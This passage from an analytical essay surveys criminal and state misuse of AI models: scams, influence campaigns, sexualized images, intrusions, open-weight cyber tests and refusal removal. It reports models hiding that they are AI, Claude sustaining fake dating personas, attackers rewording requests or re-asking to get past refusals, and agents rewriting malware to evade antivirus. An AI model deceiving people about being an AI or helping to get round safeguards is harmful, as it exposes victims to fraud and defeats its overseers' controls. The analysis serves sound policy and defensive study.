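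However, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and professional scammers would probably have done better. The partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 model can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it does this better than an experienced criminal. A one-line instruction was enough to make the models hide that they were AIs. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations the team gave them, since a friendly chat looks harmless.

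Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that had more than 10,000 monthly users and sold help with romance scams. It offered several companies' models, advertising Claude for emotionally intelligent replies and others for improving profile pictures. In one exchange that Anthropic reproduces, a user asked the bot to compliment a potential victim.

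Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that by April 2026 had automated most of the conversation on its more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for more messages with in-app coins. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to handle video calls and follow users on social media because Claude couldn't. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness.

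This took very little compute. Suppose the studio used an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and that the model read 2,000 tokens of instructions and chat history and wrote 50 tokens for each message. Two weeks of messages would have needed about 3 × 10^20 operations, twice as much as the million-email campaign above and about 1/32,000 of the European training threshold. The studio also didn't need the best model available. Anthropic reports that none of the misuse in its 2026 report involved its strongest models, apart from one case of a competitor copying a model's output.

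The later stages of a scam still depend mainly on people. In every insider account that Gressel and colleagues collected, senior specialists took over when it was time to get the money. The syndicates also needed fake trading sites and money launderers. Some of this was already cheap before AI. One worker said a copy of a trading site, with its source code, sold for a little over $200.

Insiders also said that trafficked labor cost less than paying for a model by the message. This is probably no longer true, because small models now cost less to run, but it means that for some time the syndicates could have automated their chats and had no financial reason to do so.

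Criminals have also begun using AI in the later stages of fraud. The 2025 Anthropic report describes one who used Claude to build and maintain a store that checked and resold stolen credit cards, and another who used it for a service selling synthetic identities. Both used the model to write software, which takes more capability than chatting, but existing models were again good enough.

### Persuasion in experiments

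An influence operation tries to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Models can write the posts and articles, translate them, invent fake identities to publish them under, and argue with anyone who replies. Whether a more capable model makes such an operation more dangerous depends partly on how much more persuasive large models are than small ones.

The largest study of this is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a given position. The researchers compared how strongly participants and a control group agreed with that position on a scale from 0 to 100.

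Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Post-training, meaning further training after the main run, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and a well-chosen prompt raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than a point. With post-training for persuasion, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters was about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

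The best prompts told the model to fill its answers with facts and evidence. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate, which matters little to a propagandist.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually achieve. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

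If these results hold outside the laboratory, a training threshold would do little to limit persuasion. A propagandist could make a model 27% more persuasive by changing the prompt, and the most effective post-training is far too small to reach any threshold. But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. A real operation has to find people who will read its posts, and getting them to spend several minutes arguing with a stranger about taxes is harder still.

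### The reach of real campaigns

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine operations that used Claude and rates eight of them.

| Operation | What Claude helped produce | Main distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | An FM radio station, Telegram, local news | Four |
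| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in several languages | Iranian messaging channels and other platforms | Three |
| Supporter of the Awami League in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN testimony, reports, files on critics | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organization | Three |
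| French advertising agency | Thousands of articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | Two |
| Election platform in Malaysia | Account software, rewritten news, false dossiers | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a news site | Two |
| Iranian opposition group | Messages in a real activist's name, fake spokespeople | The group's own media | Two |
| Political marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |

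How much text an operation published had little to do with how many people it reached. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles, most of which got little visible response from real readers. The operation with the highest rating had a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. Anthropic concludes that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the exceptions reached people through state media. It also says it sometimes stopped an operation before it could build an audience, so these ratings may understate what the operations would have achieved.

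OpenAI's cases from October 2026 follow the same pattern. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the company compared the operations' campaigns and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its AI-written comments on social media appeared to get little attention.

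OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They ran a fake research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that most of the center's published material seemed to be these employees' original work. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, so AI contributed somewhat to the campaign itself, but the front organization and its unwitting staff look more important.

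Another Russian operation used ChatGPT mostly for promotional posts and didn't need a model for its articles. Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on a suspect think tank's site had been copied from elsewhere online. The campaign's overall reach was limited.

### Sexualized images and abuse by text

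Harassment with images differs from phishing, fraud and influence operations because the wrongdoer needs neither money nor a large audience. A fake nude harms the person it depicts even if it reaches only one classroom or workplace.

In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit any posted picture with one click using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users began asking Grok to undress women in the pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* more cautiously estimated that Grok produced 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

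The two counts use different definitions and periods. Neither is a count of victims, because some images may have shown invented people or people who had asked for the edit. Even so, the number of real people affected must have been very large.

The users typed a short request to a consumer service, which supplied the model, the computing power and the audience. They altered no weights and mostly didn't need to trick the model. The Grok episode shows that an unmodified model can be enough for this kind of harassment if its developer leaves the safeguards weak, whereas the provisional table above assumes that such harassment needs a model someone else has adapted. Fine-tuning an image model on photos of a particular person can give a closer likeness, but few of these users would have needed that.

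Uplift was also high. Photo-editing software has made such fakes possible for decades, but each one took skill and time, and very few people would have made one of a stranger on a whim. X was able to restrict the feature in January, after a public outcry, only because the model ran on the company's own servers.

Individual cases of abuse by text have been documented, but there are no comparable counts. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who planned to have bots attack journalists from the Uyghur diaspora, discredit them as foreign fronts and mass-report their accounts. The Malaysian platform produced invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some of these requests, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister,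 according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

Almost any model can write an insult, so the limit is the number of accounts available to post them. At the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured for an eight-billion-weight model, one gaming card could write nearly 3 million 50-token messages a day. To post them all, the owner of 1,000 fake accounts would have to send 2,900 messages a day from each, and the platform would surely notice. The Malaysian operator had about that many accounts and worked hard to keep them from being shut down, using software that made each account behave normally for a while before it was put to use and regularly changed its internet address.

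### Labor, accounts and money

AI still makes a real difference, because labor limited many of these schemes and models remove much of it. In Czybik and colleagues' test, each click took the expert about 29 minutes of work, while with AI it cost about 30 cents. Writing to all 3,310 people in the AI group would have taken the expert almost ten weeks of full-time work, which few criminals would spend on one university. In Bangladesh, a single person supplied false news on a scale that would once have needed a small newsroom.

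Wrongdoers also go to some trouble to get access to good models. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, the dating-app studio bought access through resellers, and 30 of the 34 scam insiders mentioned using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. The models are presumably useful to them, but some of that usefulness may be the same convenience any office worker gets from a chatbot. For example, a Russian operative who uses ChatGPT to write reports to the boss saves time but doesn't necessarily deceive more people.

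How much the saved labor matters depends on what else the wrongdoer needs. A romance scammer who can chat with ten times as many people still needs someone to close the deal and launder the money, but can hire those people with the extra profit. A propagandist needs a trusted outlet, such as a radio station, which is harder to buy. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake image needs nothing else, so cheap image editing probably has the highest uplift of anything discussed here, although it needs no more compute than the rest.

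OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The figure comes from the company's internal data and covers only its own service, where it can ban scammers, so it excludes fraudsters who run open-weight models at home.

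## Malware and network intrusion

A network intruder has to find a weakness, get in, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, and copy the data or lock it for ransom, preferably without being detected. Intruders use malware, software written to do harm, for some of these steps. Attackers now use AI models at every step, but the choice of model matters more here than in fraud. A clumsy scam email still fools some people, while an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, usually does nothing if it is slightly wrong.

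### What attackers use models for

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed count. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each user did with Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
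| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of this is programming that attackers do before the attack, and 80% of the users did it with Claude Code, which ordinary programmers also use. Few asked for help once they were inside a network and had to react to what they found there.

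That began to change in the second six months, when tool development became less common and looking for accounts on a compromised system became more common. The share of users whom Guru and colleagues scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Anthropic's own score combines how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have. It doesn't measure whether attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't random, and it can't include anyone who ran an open-weight model privately.

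A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28), and the number of methods they used was also a weak guide to it. The highest-scoring case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, used 30 methods, but several low-risk users used more. The campaign differed in its agent software, which let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human help. Under the rule above, it still needed only inference.

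### Two campaigns

The most extensive intrusion described in Anthropic's September 2026 report was the work of a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly Ukrainian and European government bodies, embassies and defense companies. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

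The group's most worrying innovation was using AI agents to get its malware past antivirus software. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's tools, rewrote any that were detected, and repeated this until the tools passed. People stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. Attackers normally have to spend time rewriting malware once a security company learns to recognize it, which gives defenders a break. A group like this could presumably have done the same work by hand, so AI mainly made it faster and less laborious.

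The other campaign involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They had no particular targets and searched huge amounts of public software for passwords and access keys that developers had left in by mistake. They tried the ones they found and looked for customer data wherever one worked. In one case they went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. They also took over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

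The affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used them to run further attacks. One key worked for about three weeks. With stolen keys, the attackers didn't pay for their own inference, and their activity appeared under the victim's name.

The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. As with the scams and influence operations above, none of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against cyber misuse. The attackers probably didn't need a better model and probably couldn't get one either. The thefts above succeeded with the weaker models, while a different, Russian-speaking group in the report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. Some criminals evidently think a better model is worth a lot of effort. The report also covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

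British officials have seen a similar pattern outside any one company's service. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attacks had not yet risen in step with the flood of newly discovered software flaws. By late November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the agency mainly blames freely available attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

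Routine intrusion is therefore inference-only.

### How far open-weight models trail

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared open-weight models with closed ones to see what an attacker could do without a closed model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports two tests. The first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does. Eighteen were within reach of a technically minded beginner, and eight would normally require someone with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

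GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a Claude model five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on and because a model can stall by failing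 to solve a step or by losing track of a long plan.

These results also show that an "inference-only" attack can still need human operators. In mid-2026, no open-weight model in the test could take over even a small, weakly defended network by itself. The ShinyHunters affiliates succeeded with models of roughly this strength because people chose the targets, supplied stolen keys and stepped in when needed.

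A full run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For a model that uses 40 billion weights per token, 100 million tokens come to

2 × (4 × 10^10 weights) × (10^8 tokens) = 8 × 10^18 operations.

That is about a twentieth of the computation calculated earlier for the million-email campaign, and less than a millionth of the European training threshold. With a more capable model, a better attack can need less computation than a crude one.

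However, more inference does help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, first completed the 32-step network in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Results were still improving when the runs reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with such a model could probably have succeeded more often by using more tokens.

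Safeguards barely affected the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again. AISI made no special effort to maximize these models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anyone without access would still have had to train a frontier model to carry out the attacks that only Mythos Preview could.

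Within months, Z.ai had a rival model, GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws by having it practice in controlled environments. The company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 ranked third among the models Z.ai tried, behind the same two. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, and meanwhile let only selected security partners use the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after their release.

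For those two weeks, an attack that needed a model as good as GLM-5.3 required only inference for Z.ai's staff and partners, and was out of reach for outsiders without access to an equally good model. After Z.ai published the weights, the attack required only inference for anyone with suitable hardware. Publishing the weights involved no training, so the change would not have shown up under a rule that counts training operations.

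Two weeks probably didn't give defenders much time. In 2025 the median company took 43 days to fix a critical flaw, up from 32 days the year before, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). At that speed, a company would still have been exposed after two weeks to a flaw that Z.ai's partners found on the first day. The earlier restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months, mostly because an equal model was hard to train. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register to use their models most capable of building exploits, with no end date.

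It is unclear how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work at or with Anthropic, say both models are strong at building complete exploits on their own. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in these conclusions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So GLM-5.3 is probably somewhat weaker overall but able to do some of the same work.

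GLM-5.3 Flash can't run on one gaming card. Its 320 billion weights take up 160 gigabytes at four bits each, enough to fill the memory of five RTX 5090 cards. An attacker with only one card would have to rent data-center chips or use a company that hosts the model. Neither is difficult, but both leave a customer record.

### Turning Firefox's repairs into attacks

Epoch AI provided the clearest evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do in practice. When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, the fixed code is often public for days or weeks before users receive the update. During this period, called the patch gap, an attacker who works out what the fix was for can attack everyone who doesn't have it yet, though this used to take scarce expertise.

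Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 chose and combined flaws in the Firefox browser on its own after one initial instruction. They gave it a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. The goal was a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use such a page to take saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

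*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that each took between 12 and 48 hours.

The six successes are not fully independent. Each time, the model had to escape the sealed-off part of the browser that handles web pages, and it seems to have done so by rediscovering the same unpublished flaw. Firefox 159, released on 27 October after Epoch AI warned Mozilla, fixed that flaw. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after using about $100,000 of compute. So an open-weight model can now break one major browser under favorable conditions, which is much less than being able to break any browser at any time.

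Even so, this is a large change from the summer. Firefox has about 200 million users and a capable security team. At the early-2024 price used above (at least $100 million for 10^26 operations), $1,000 would have bought at most 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the European threshold. If compute now costs a tenth as much, $1,000 buys at most one thousandth of the threshold.

Closed models could do this kind of work earlier. In a similar test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic's publicly available models built fewer, and only with their safeguards switched off.

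### Hardened networks and restricted models

The strongest closed models have moved further ahead since then. After Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network, AISI built harder ones with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that takes security seriously. Its designers planted no route for an attacker to find and had the security design reviewed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

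This was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures still suggest that the network was hard to attack.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clearer limits, from tests where the model had to find unpublished flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges.

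A paying customer doesn't get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. About one trick in twelve still works, but an intrusion takes a long series of requests, and an attacker has to get through all of them before the company notices and closes the account. How often determined attackers can do this is unknown, and which category the hardest attacks belong in depends on it.

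The boundary in December 2026 runs roughly as follows.

| Target | A model that is good enough | Who needs only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with known flaws, exposed keys or reused passwords | Many open-weight and closed models, with a person directing them | Almost anyone |
| Firefox users waiting for a repair that is already public, as of autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Anyone who can rent the hardware for about $1,000 |
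| A hardened network with no known way in | GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards | OpenAI's staff, approved testers, and anyone who steals the weights or defeats the safeguards |

For an ordinary subscriber, an attack on a hardened network still needs frontier training, because no open-weight model has matched these results. If open-weight models keep lagging frontier models by four to seven months, as they have recently, one could match these results by about mid-2027. But AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

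### Whether the tests exaggerate the danger

The usual objection to results like these is that nobody was defending the test networks. AISI agrees that its 32-step network lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. This matters because a model that tries every route will eventually get into an undefended network, but defenders would notice the attempts. The NCSC says current attack software is easy to detect, although future versions may be built for stealth.

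The objection applies best to organizations that have someone monitoring their networks. Many don't, or they respond slowly. A security team that checks its alerts the next morning would have missed the ShinyHunters affiliates' three-hour takeover. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The test networks are therefore a poor guide to how a well-run bank would fare, but a better guide to how a neglected company server would.

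Defenders have the same models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone.

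Open-weight models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because safeguards on American frontier models stopped them from helping. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic, Papadatos, who calls this claim overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

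The evidence favors Papadatos for now, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the patch. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that a burst of patches can help attackers for a while, since each published patch reveals a flaw in machines that haven't installed it. In July 2026 a security researcher told Axios of an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. Firefox can update most of its users quickly, but a hospital first has to check that an update won't break its equipment.

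## What fine-tuning adds to misuse

Hardly any of the fraudsters, propagandists and intruders described so far needed to change a model's weights. People who fine-tune a model for harm usually want to stop it from refusing requests, make it better at one kind of task, or make it reproduce a particular person. Fine-tuning is much more necessary for some of these aims than for others.

### Removing refusals

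*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) shows how cheaply people can undo safety training by citing a 2023 case in which doing so for Llama 2 Chat cost less than $200. That price is out of date because people can now remove refusals from open weights with little or no training. Removing them without training isn't strictly fine-tuning, but it belongs in the same class because it also requires the weights and uses far too little compute to reach any threshold.

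A model can keep its abilities after its refusals are removed. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers removed the refusals from a copy to see what an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general tests, such as a set of difficult science questions.

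The danger added by removing a model's refusals depends on what the model knows. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models with half a billion to 405 billion weights before and after removing their refusals. They scored each model by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complied with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science and computer security. The difference between the original and altered models' scores grew with model size.

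An invented example shows why. Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 70%, and both comply with 5% of dangerous requests before the change and 95% after it. Multiplying accuracy by compliance rate gives a score that rises from 0.02 to 0.38 for the small model and from 0.035 to 0.665 for the large one. The large model's score rises more because its refusals had been blocking more correct answers, even though both models refused equally often. Multiple-choice accuracy is a crude measure of useful help, since guessing among four answers scores 25%.

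Toh and Jain conclude that a developer can't learn much about altered copies of a model by testing the original. Nobody is required to test an altered copy before using it.

None of this shows that wrongdoers need altered models. In the phishing experiments, rewording requests was enough to get past refusals, and AISI got DeepSeek V4-Pro to attempt hacking tasks just by asking again. Refusals should be harder to get past for terrorism, since developers have strong reasons to train their models not to help with it.

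### How models respond to terrorist requests

In July 2026 the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published what it calls the first AI benchmark built specifically for terrorist misuse. Its researchers put almost 2,500 requests in English to 27 leading models, with no follow-up questions. The nonprofit's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

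The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. They complied with 17% of requests in their original form and 42% when the researchers presented the same requests as research. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third in several other weapons categories.

Two open-weight models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the unaltered models, Anthropic's closed model Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 were the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, and two models from the French company Mistral did worst. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was, but only four of the 27 models were closed, too few for a general comparison. Falcon3's result shows that a developer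 can release an open-weight model that refuses well, although someone can still remove its refusals.

A larger run of tests followed in October, covering more than 130 models. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three in five failed, including every altered model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after alteration.

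The overall failure rate sounds worse than it is. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. A model with a 1% chance of fully answering each of 100 such requests would fail 63% of the time. The rule is defensible because one complete answer could be enough for an attacker, but the July figures are a better guide to how often a single question gets a harmful answer. The altered models, all of which failed, also raised the overall rate.

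An attacker can choose whichever capable enough model refuses least. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals therefore helps the attacker only when every model capable of the task refuses reliably. Based on the July results, that is plausible for explosives but unlikely for much of the rest of an attack plan.

The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that, apart from a single extremist chatbot, the October study found no sign that organized groups were using the models it tested. Tech Against Terrorism also lists more than 30 publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which someone got practical help from AI, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The two findings are compatible because someone can plan an attack with an ordinary chatbot without belonging to a group. The list doesn't establish that any of the attacks would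 have failed without AI.

### How altered models spread

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,471 altered models on Hugging Face, not counting copies, published by at least 1,055 accounts between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users compressed and republished these models an average of 2.4 times each. Compression lets the models run on consumer hardware. Of the altered models and their copies, 41% had between three and eight billion weights, a size that suits a gaming card or a laptop.

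This copying makes takedowns much less effective. One of the busiest republishing accounts, which had released 936 compressed models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files, but Garcia and colleagues say other copies still circulate. They found that three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, so a hosting site could disrupt the supply more by acting against a few republishers than by pursuing the many people who alter models. The effect might not last, since compressing a model is routine work that others could take over.

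The supply of altered models is growing quickly. Producers published about 89 new ones a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once the work became easier to automate. The Express Tribune reported that by late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had found more than 29,000 repositories (public project pages) on Hugging Face advertising uncensored or unprotected models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had identified just over 11,000 such models a year earlier. The last two counts can't be compared directly, because the researchers searched in different ways and one model can appear in many repositories.

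Many of the users probably mean no harm. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend altered models. An AI model classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest, mainly chatbots and document-processing tools, could serve good or bad purposes. No human checked the accuracy of these classifications, so the 25% is a rough figure. Hugging Face says it moderates content that breaks its rules, but warns that some of Tech Against Terrorism's proposals could undermine open research.

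The hacking tools in this collection use altered models that other people had published. Their makers added instructions, software and an interface but did not modify the weights further. Even people who build and distribute tools for crime can therefore rely on someone else's fine-tuning.

Nearly everyone who wants a model without refusals therefore only needs to run one that has already been altered. They may not even need their own hardware, because at least one company sells access to altered models over the internet. The exception is a newly released model that refuses reliably and hasn't been altered yet.

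### Adding a skill

Removing refusals gives people access to abilities a model already has. Training it in a new skill could be more serious, because it might produce a capability that no available model has. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is an unusually thorough test of this, because OpenAI had the best available training methods and tried to make its own model as dangerous as it could.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They further trained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion weights, using reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. They produced one version specialized in biology and another in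 hacking.

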